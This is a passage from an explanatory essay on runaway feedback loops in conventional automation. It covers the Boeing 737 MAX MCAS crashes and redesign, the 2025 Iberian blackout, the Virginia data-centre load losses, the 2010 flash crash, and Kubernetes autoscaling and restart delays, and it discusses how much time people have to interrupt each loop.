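In these four rounds, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed for ten. He also pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (about 46 kilograms) of force, but this was no longer enough to hold the nose up. The flight data recording ended 60 seconds after he took control. All 189 people on board died.

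### Ethiopian Airlines 302: a loop stopped too late

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered flight crews to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure under certain conditions. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, therefore had official guidance that the Lion Air crews had lacked. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes the sequence of events.

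Shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS activated for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled with a force of about 90 pounds but trimmed for only two seconds, which recovered 0.2 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. This time the captain trimmed for nine seconds, cutting the activation short. The first officer twice suggested the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed.

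The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches about 38 seconds after the first activation began, far sooner than the crew that had landed in Jakarta. MCAS issued a third command five seconds later, but the stabiliser did not move. The loop had stopped, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, half its value before the first activation. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem in 2011, when stopping the automated search for storage space did not create any more space.

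The aircraft was also getting faster. Its engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and within a minute it had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The force of the air on the stabiliser increases with speed, which probably made the trim wheel too hard to turn. For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

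During this time the captain asked the first officer to review the warnings and then identified the left angle-of-attack sensor. About 20 seconds later the crew restored power to the trim motor and made two short nose-up inputs. These reset MCAS, which activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1 unit. The aircraft dived, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after the activation began. All 157 people on board died.

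The crew might have recovered if they had held the trim switch for longer. At the rate the Lion Air captain had achieved, about 12 seconds of continuous trim would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units, and the crew could then have cut power to the trim motor again. But this assumes the motor could still move the stabiliser that fast at a much higher airspeed, and the pilots had to work out what to do while struggling to keep the nose up.

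Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report's probable cause, which was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own comments, an unusual step, after the final report left them out (NTSB, 2022). It later disputed several more findings and repeated that the Ethiopian investigators had given too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The two views are partly compatible. MCAS created the emergency, but the aircraft's speed and the length of the pilots' trim inputs affected their chances of recovery.

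### Noticing, recognising and stopping

All three crews quickly noticed that something was wrong. On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But to recognise the loop, a pilot had to connect several movements with one cause. Lion Air's earlier crew did this after three movements, and the Ethiopian crew after two. KNKT found that the crew of Lion Air 610 never recognised the problem as a runaway stabiliser, even after more than 20 movements.

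The pilots' successful corrections may have made the loop harder to recognise. Each time the captain of Lion Air 610 trimmed, the aircraft became manageable again, and he had only a few seconds before the next activation. One pilot was busy with the controls and the other with the checklist, so neither was free to look for a pattern. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because there are only three flights to compare.

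The alarms indicated other problems. The stick shaker warned that the aircraft was close to a stall, which usually means that it is too slow. On the Ethiopian flight, a second alarm warned that the aircraft was too fast, and both continued until near the end of the flight. On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the figure on the controller's radar came from the aircraft's own transmitter, so it was not an independent check. The crew did not declare an emergency, and controllers gave them eight heading changes after they reported a control problem.

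The crews also lacked useful information. The manuals and training for the Lion Air pilots did not mention MCAS. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT concluded that this warning would have led engineers to the faulty sensor. A trim wheel turning by itself was a poor clue, because an older function on the 737 also moves the stabiliser automatically, most often during take-off and climb.

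Boeing's safety assessment had also missed the loop, because it treated an unwanted activation as a single event. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the accompanying alarms. The tests also did not include the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement. The resulting hazard rating did not require a more detailed analysis, which could have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

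This supports the idea that checks on single actions can miss a loop, but the assessment relied on people to catch what it missed. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change within three seconds. The pilots usually began pulling back on the controls within that time, but they took much longer to understand what was happening. Even on the flight that landed, the crew took 220 seconds to recognize the problem.

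### A redesign that relies less on pilots

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved a new design in November 2020. The software now compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not use them for MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about 21 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and at least 49 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have prevented the MCAS activations on all three flights.

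MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Using the trim switches no longer resets it, and the angle must return to a low value before MCAS can act again. The software also limits how far it moves the stabiliser in total, so that the pilots keep enough control to raise or lower the nose with the column alone. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that pilots can override MCAS at any time.

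These protections cover different failures. If both sensors gave similar false readings, the comparison would not detect the error, but MCAS could still act only once and within its limit. The drawback of the comparison is that the aircraft loses MCAS when the sensors disagree. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* considers this acceptable because MCAS is useful but not necessary for flying the aircraft. The article also notes that little of the program had to change to make a false activation harmless.

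A separate monitor now compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and can stop a faulty stabiliser command from either one. Pilots received more training and eight new or revised procedures, but the FAA no longer accepted a design in which safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system depended on how soon the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

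## Power grids: protection that acts before operators can

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal went from normal voltages to a total blackout in less than 110 seconds. By comparison, the Lion Air crew that landed safely took 220 seconds to recognise what MCAS was doing. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

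ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. In earlier large blackouts, the equipment that disconnected in a chain was mostly power lines, according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026).

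Equipment with fixed settings carried out these disconnections, and it also disconnected data centres in Virginia from the grid in July 2024. Both cases are therefore evidence about conventional automation, even though some data centres run AI models.

### How losing a generator can raise the voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Too much voltage damages equipment, so a protective relay, a very simple agent, disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set threshold. The relay's local purpose is to protect that generator.

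Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, while lightly loaded ones produce it. Generators can absorb a surplus, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

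A generator that absorbs reactive power helps hold down the voltage for its neighbours. If its relay disconnects it, the grid loses that absorption, and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, which can push the next generator past its disconnection threshold.

An invented example shows when this becomes a chain reaction. Suppose five plants are set to disconnect at 430, 433, 436, 439 and 442 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 4 kV. If a disturbance lifts the voltage to 430 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 434 kV. The second plant then disconnects, raising it to 438 kV, and so on until all five have disconnected and the voltage is 450 kV. If each disconnection added only 2 kV, the voltage would stop at 432 kV and the other four plants would stay connected.

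The chain continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage enough to reach the next threshold. More reactive power in reserve makes each rise smaller, and higher thresholds make the chain harder to start. A short delay in each relay lets a brief spike pass without disconnecting anything.

### Half an hour of corrections

Wind and solar output in Spain was ordinary for a spring day, and the country was exporting about 5 gigawatts (GW). At 12:03 PM, power and voltage on the grid began to swing back and forth about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this five-minute oscillation to converters, the electronics that link equipment such as solar plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, a slower oscillation followed, swinging about every five seconds, as large regions of the European grid moved against one another.

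Operators in Spain and France had an agreed procedure for dealing with oscillations. They switched on extra lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and fixed the power on the direct-current link between the two countries (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). The oscillations died away. But the lines were now more lightly loaded, because less power was spread over more of them, and this raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

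The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and these reactors stayed disconnected after the dip ended. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand.

### Seventy-eight seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages had settled below 420 kV, the upper limit for lines of this type in most of Europe. Large renewable plants in Spain then cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). These plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units at 50 MW. When the plants cut their output, they absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage, and they did not adjust their reactive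 power to bring it back down.

Before the larger disconnections, small wind and solar plants also cut their output or disconnected, and local networks began to draw more power from the main grid. The panel attributes part of the extra demand to rooftop solar systems that disconnected because the voltage was too high.

| Time | Event | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Small plants cut output or disconnect, and local networks draw more power | About 525 MW |
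| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
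| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. The disconnections sped up, with Badajoz following Granada by 19 seconds and the next group following about a second later. Generators in Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with those in the rest of Europe, and the links between them failed.

The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its main-grid side was a normal 417.9 kV. Its relay was responding to overvoltage, so the excess was probably on the other side, in the local network that served the plants. The panel found that the voltage controls in some of these local networks did not suit the needs of the wider grid.

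Modern Power Systems notes that the panel's factual report of October 2025 gave no reason for the next step, the two Badajoz disconnections. The report recorded a voltage of 435.4 kV at one of them, but losing the plant may already have affected that reading. The panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators. The rising voltage and the order of events fit the feedback loop well, but the records don't confirm what triggered every relay.

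### Emergency plans for a different fault

Both countries had an automatic last defence, and it worked as designed. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and relays disconnect some customers to restore the balance. This is called load shedding, and the same method rescued several of the overloaded computer systems described earlier.

High voltage caused the shortage of generation on this grid, and load shedding does not correct high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Some load-shedding schemes disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the customers, so the grid loses generation it needs.

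According to the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but once it had begun, more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

The panel recommends that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage and that grid operators automate the shunt reactors. Automatic reactors would be another fast agent and would need settings suited to the grid, because they could switch on and off every few seconds if they responded to every swing of an oscillation. A controller that averaged the voltage over ten seconds would smooth out swings with periods of 1.6 or five seconds, and in principle could still have acted in the 19 seconds between the events in Granada and Badajoz.

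### Who was responsible

The panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. It found weaknesses in the conduct of the grid operator, the generators and the regulators, and each group has a defence.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, was responsible for having enough voltage control available. On the evening before the blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia that should have run all the next day became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight, but after safety studies in the morning, the operator concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that the plants it had scheduled were sufficient to control the voltage and that the system had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends. It again denied wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian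 blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The simulations support its point about inertia, but they also show that too little reactive power was available, either because too little was scheduled or because plants did not deliver it.

Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. If they had done so more often, the operator's schedule might have been adequate. But the rules did not specify how quickly generators should respond to voltage changes and set no financial penalty for falling short. The panel also acknowledged that some plants might have had exemptions. Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements. Some relays disconnected plants before the voltage reached the level at which disconnection was permitted, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a spike pass.

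Owners of wind and solar plants can answer that Spanish rules required them to keep reactive power in proportion to output. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts denied these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout. The panel's findings suggest that how the plants controlled voltage mattered more than whether they were renewable, though the findings do not settle energy policy.

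Spanish rules left very little margin. They allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on the main grid but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on the generator's age. Much of the behaviour that sustained the loop was therefore legal. That shifts much of the responsibility towards the people who wrote the rules, though not the responsibility for relays that disconnected too early.

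The panel's members came from grid operators and regulators, including Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, but not from generating companies. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the work.

### Three dips in a minute: Virginia, July 2024

Customers can also disconnect from a grid to protect themselves. On 10 July 2024, a group of data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power within about 80 seconds, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. NERC, the US body that sets reliability standards for the grid, described the event in its January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

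At about 7:00 PM a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line disconnected it, then tried to reconnect it three times. This is standard practice because many short circuits clear on their own, as when a branch falls off a line. This one was permanent, so the attempts caused new short circuits. The area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 70 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

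Data centres have batteries or flywheels to carry them through voltage dips. A common battery system takes over at once and switches back to grid power when the voltage recovers. Some data centres also counted the dips, under a rule that Bauer (2025), in a presentation for NERC, called "3 strikes you're out". In a typical version, three dips within a minute moved the whole site to backup power, where it stayed until someone switched it back by hand.

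The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid with it. The first three dips had lasted a sixth of a second in total, yet this demand stayed disconnected for hours. NERC does not explain why reconnecting required a manual step, but operators may want to check that the grid is steady first, because repeated dips may warn of a longer outage and batteries can carry a data centre only briefly. Some sites also used flywheels linked to diesel engines, which usually need a manual transfer in any case.

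The loss of demand raised the voltage to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. The frequency returned to normal in about four minutes. NERC considered the risk that evening small but expected it to grow with the number of data centres.

A local rule caused this lasting change, but there was no full feedback loop. The later short circuits followed the line equipment's own timing and were not caused by the data centres disconnecting. The demand stayed off the grid because a person had to operate a switch to reconnect it, so this was not a metastable failure either.

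Two sensible programs combined badly in this case. The line equipment kept retrying, and the data centres counted the dip from each retry as new evidence of an unreliable grid. The recorded times show that raising the limit from three dips to four would not have helped, because the fourth came just over 21 seconds after the first. A limit of five would have kept the data centres connected, since no minute contained more than four dips. Spacing the attempts so that no more than two dips fell within any minute would also have worked, but the line would then have taken longer to return after a short circuit that did clear. NERC advised grid companies to consider sensitive customers when timing these attempts.

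### The larger repeat of July 2026

Two years later, on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid in the same part of Virginia after a line failed. PJM, which runs the grid there and in neighbouring states, called it the largest such event it had experienced. PJM's explanation describes a feedback loop in which a first wave of data centres, with 2,970 MW of demand, switched to backup power and raised the voltage, which then caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave the grid. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the overall drop.

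*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a timeline from Dominion, the local power company, of the attempts to reconnect the failed line. The first wave left three seconds after one attempt, and the second left ten seconds after another. Dominion's preliminary conclusion is that data centres left during the reconnection attempts. Another possible explanation is therefore that a rule that counts dips caused part of both waves, and high voltage may have added to the second. Until the companies publish more detail, the feedback loop is possible but not established.

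If this was a feedback loop, it stopped after two rounds. Capacitors disconnected automatically as the voltage rose, and operators took further steps. Two shunt reactors came into service 85 and 135 seconds after the second wave, according to the log, but demand had already dropped by then. The data centres returned within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024.

### Asking data centres to stay connected

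In January 2025, NERC mainly advised grid companies to gather more information. It asked them to obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, calculate how much demand they might lose, and agree on how fast those customers may return. If 1,500 MW came back all at once, it could cause a new disturbance.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that most grid companies still lacked adequate procedures. The alert lists seven "essential actions". For example, planners should include data centres' protection settings in their models, and companies should install recorders to capture what happens during a fault. Where possible, companies should also test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent. Companies only had to acknowledge the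 alert and report on their progress, and NERC could not penalise them for leaving the actions undone.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

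PJM said in August that this first set would not require ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, and that it expected NERC to add that requirement in 2027. PJM has acted sooner in its own region. Egan and Choi (2026) presented ride-through limits for voltage and frequency in September, and PJM (2026) filed a proposal with FERC on 16 November to keep large computing sites connected during transmission grid faults.

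The electronics in wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor faults, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Data centre owners have less reason to cooperate, because disconnecting protects their computers while staying connected mostly benefits everyone else.

### The time left for people

Operators could not reasonably have stopped the Spanish cascade once the large plants began to disconnect. An operator who understood the problem as soon as the Granada transformer disconnected would have had 19 seconds to choose a reactor and connect it by hand before Badajoz followed. The next disconnections left about one second. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) makes the same point about data centres, whose sudden disconnections leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

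The overvoltage that helped to cause the blackout was too short to count as a violation on the official scale for classifying grid incidents. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's final report that the blog gruizlegal reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The scale counts high voltage only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds.

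However perceptive people are, they can only interrupt a loop that lasts longer than they need to understand the problem, choose an action and carry it out. This limits the claim that people are better than automated checks at interrupting loops. Operators had hours during Amazon's outages and pilots had a few minutes at most on the 737 MAX, but grid operators in Spain had too little time to do anything useful.

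Some earlier human actions helped create the conditions for the cascade. The operators had good reason to damp the oscillations, and they succeeded, but they left the grid with a higher voltage and with reactors out of service. It would be unfair to say that they caused the blackout, because the panel's simulations point to a lack of reactive reserves, and the oscillations might have done harm of their own. Their procedure dealt with the oscillations but gave too little weight to the risk of high voltage. This is close to Bialek's diagnosis that the direct cause was an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability.

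The danger could also have been noticed before the last half hour. EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage relays had often disconnected generators and customers before. Investigating any of those events could have revealed a relay with the wrong setting. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when no blackout follows.

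## Automatic pauses in markets and server clusters

Operators had no time to stop the Spanish cascade by hand, but an automatic pause may have ended an equally fast collapse in the US futures market on 6 May 2010. Prices had fallen 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds when the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. They steadied once trading resumed and soon began to recover.

This "flash crash" came on a day when shares were already falling over worries about European government debt. The main share indices dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. According to CNNMoney (2010), the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and the market briefly lost $1 trillion in value. The programs involved followed rules that people had set, so the crash is evidence about conventional automation.

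### A seller that followed volume

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. At 2:32 PM that day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. These contracts rise and fall with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary, quotes a New York Times article naming the seller as Waddell & Reed.

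The company left the sale to a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast the contracts sold. Following volume usually makes sense because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers. The whole sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the same company had combined human traders with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

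High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 PM. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume. The extra volume made the selling program send its orders faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones.

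A simple model shows how this feeds back. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, B the volume of all unrelated trading, and m the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within the minute. Then

s(t+1) = 0.09 · (B + m · s(t))

Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and unrelated trading comes to 50,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 4,950 a minute. If fast traders pass the contracts around so that each changes hands six times, sales settle at about 9,800 a minute, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. Above about 11 times, sales keep growing, because each minute's selling adds enough volume to increase the program's sales in the next.

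By 2:45 PM the fast traders were mostly trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Volume had become a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, much as the ticket rate in the simulated database stopped reflecting finished work.

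### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 PM a safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, it acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

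During those five seconds, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came forward. The selling program continued until about 2:51 PM. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising rapidly. Since the program kept selling, the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return before the next trade set a lower price.

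This is strong evidence for automatic interruption, because nobody could have diagnosed the loop and closed the market by hand within the 15 seconds of the steepest fall. But it is a single event, and prices might have turned at about that moment anyway.

### Disputes over the cause

The recovery also makes it less clear how much the selling program mattered, because prices rose while it was selling faster than before. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors with longer-term reasons to sell sold over 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for 35,000 of these, less than half. Investors with longer-term reasons to buy bought only about 50,000. Without the program's sales, the two sides would have roughly balanced, though some of those buyers may have bought only because prices had fallen.

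Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never sent orders priced to trade immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said that there was "no one culprit" but that the sale had sent already nervous markets into shock.

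Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their usual trading had caused no such crash on the earlier days, so the size and speed of the sale probably mattered, just as a large surge can overload a server that copes with small ones. But the regulators had based part of their account on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent evidence.

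### Pauses that removed the buyers

In the stock market, automatic pauses helped cause a second crisis. Many trading firms had programs that stopped when prices moved too far, so staff could check for bad data and assess their losses. After the fall in futures, many of these programs stopped at about the same time. Some firms then returned with smaller or less attractive offers, and others withdrew. Some switched to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only a few securities because volume had risen almost tenfold.

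Orders to sell kept arriving, and some could be filled only at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price, but the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. By about 3:00 PM, firms had checked their data and resumed trading, and most prices were back to normal.

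The pauses had different effects because Stop Logic stopped buying and selling together, whereas a firm that paused alone withdrew its offers to buy while others' sell orders kept coming. Spain's generators had a similar effect on their grid when they disconnected to avoid damage.

A pause at a single exchange can also fail if orders move elsewhere. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three large companies, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed, shares in one of the three, Accenture, fell to one cent. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, did not trigger that day because prices had not fallen far enough.

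The SEC soon approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The CFTC and SEC staff also considered price bands, which block trades outside a set range while letting others continue. Bands would have prevented the one-cent trades, but investors need prices to move quickly when there is real news.

### How Kubernetes adds and removes capacity

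Engineers use similar limits every day in Kubernetes, software that runs programs on clusters of servers. Its autoscaler, a conventional controller, adds and removes copies of a program. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* sets out, it checks the load every 15 seconds by default and calculates

copies needed = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

If ten copies are running at 75 per cent load and the target is 50 per cent, the service needs 15. The autoscaler makes no change while the measured load is within 10 per cent of the target, which here means from 45 to 55 per cent. It adds copies without waiting. When removing them, it uses the highest number of copies it calculated in the last five minutes, so a brief dip in traffic does not shrink the service.

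Suppose the load has just risen to 75 per cent and a new copy takes three minutes to start work. A cruder controller applies the formula every 15 seconds to all the copies it has ordered, but measures the load only on the ten that are working. At the first check it raises the total to 15. At the next, the load is still 75 per cent, so it multiplies by 1.5 again and raises the total to 23, then 35, 53 and 80. It makes 12 checks before the first new copies start work, bringing the total to 1,368 when the service needs only 15.

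If the crude controller waits three minutes after each change, it orders five copies, and the load is back at 50 per cent when they start work, so it orders no more. But the wait delays its response if demand rises again in the meantime. If the load on the ten working copies reaches 100 per cent after one minute, the service needs 20 copies, but the controller does not order the extra five until minute 3, and they start work at minute 6.

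Kubernetes avoids the runaway without this wait. When it calculates whether to add copies, it counts those still starting as having no load. Ten copies at 75 per cent and five at zero average 50 per cent, so it adds no more. If demand rises again and brings the average to 67 per cent, it immediately adds five more.

| Minutes since demand first rose | Copies needed | Copies working if the controller waits | Copies working if it counts those still starting |
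| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 to 4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| After 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Many Beer Game players forgot the beer they had already ordered, the same mistake the crude controller makes. A controller that counts the copies it has already requested can act quickly in a slow system, but only if it can identify which ones are still starting. Some programs use a lot of processor time as they start, so the documentation advises developers not to let a copy report that it is ready until that burst is over. It also warns that average load can hide one overloaded component, as happened with GitHub's sidecars, and offers a setting that measures components separately.

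### Longer waits between restarts

Kubernetes also restarts programs that crash, and it waits longer after each failure. *Pod Lifecycle* lists the delays as 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then five minutes each time. The delay resets to 10 seconds once a program has run for ten minutes without problems. Without such delays, a program that crashed every few seconds could use so much of a server's capacity that it disrupted healthy programs on the same server.

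The growing delay can also keep a service down after the original fault is fixed. If a program crashes immediately whenever its database is unavailable, Kubernetes restarts it 10, 30, 70, 150, 310 and 610 seconds after the first crash. If the database returns at 320 seconds, the program stays down for almost five more minutes.

Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a design proposal, describes machine-learning jobs in which one program waiting like this holds up all the others. It proposes delays that start at one second and never exceed one minute. With these delays, the next attempt in the example would come at 363 seconds, 43 seconds after the database returned. The shorter delays remain an experimental option that is off by default, but operators can now lower the five-minute maximum on individual servers.

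Caution is reasonable here because each restart triggers status updates to the cluster's central control server, and enough of them could make that server unresponsive and bring down the whole cluster. When developers tested 110 programs that crashed and restarted instantly, an existing limit held the updates to about five a second, but the central server's processor use still doubled.

The ten-minute reset leaves another gap. If a program crashes every 12 minutes, its restart delay resets each time, so Kubernetes never slows it down, even though it crashes about 120 times a day. Rackspace's *CrashLoopBackOff in Kubernetes* points out that an alert for the usual crash-loop status will never go off. An operator who checked the restart count would see the problem, but so would an automated check that counted restarts over a day.

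### Choosing the right limit

A fixed waiting period removes the lag in the heated-tank equation. It works well when engineers know the settling time and the system can tolerate the delay. Growing delays suit faults of unknown length because they allow a few quick attempts, then reduce the load from further attempts. However, they slow recovery after a long fault.

Setting the thresholds for starting and stopping far enough apart prevents a different kind of loop, which can occur even if every action takes effect at once. Suppose a controller adds a copy when load exceeds 60 per cent and removes one when it falls below 50 per cent. Four copies at 61 per cent become five at just under 49 per cent, so the controller removes one, and the load returns to 61 per cent. This cycle could repeat forever even with steady traffic. Lowering the second threshold to 40 per cent breaks the cycle, but the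 company may pay for a copy it does not need. The redesigned MCAS uses the same idea.

Limiting the size of each change helps when the measurement itself is wrong. By default, once its five-minute look-back has passed, Kubernetes can cut a service to its minimum size in a single step. An operator can instead limit it to removing 10 per cent of the copies each minute. A false reading would then take six minutes to reduce 80 copies to 40, which gives people time to step in. But if the false reading persists, a limit on speed only postpones the damage. A minimum number of copies limits the total loss, and a maximum would have stopped the crude controller long before it reached 1,368 copies. Both limits also apply in a real emergency, however, so a maximum of 30 copies will hold back a service that needs 40.

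Giving only one controller charge of a setting prevents two controllers from overriding each other's changes. In Kubernetes, a configuration file may specify 10 copies of a program while the autoscaler has raised the number to 15. Each time an engineer applies the file, the number drops to 10 and the autoscaler raises it again. The documentation therefore recommends removing the number from the file. However, Kubernetes defaults to one copy when the number is missing, so removing it may shut down all but one copy until the autoscaler raises the number again.

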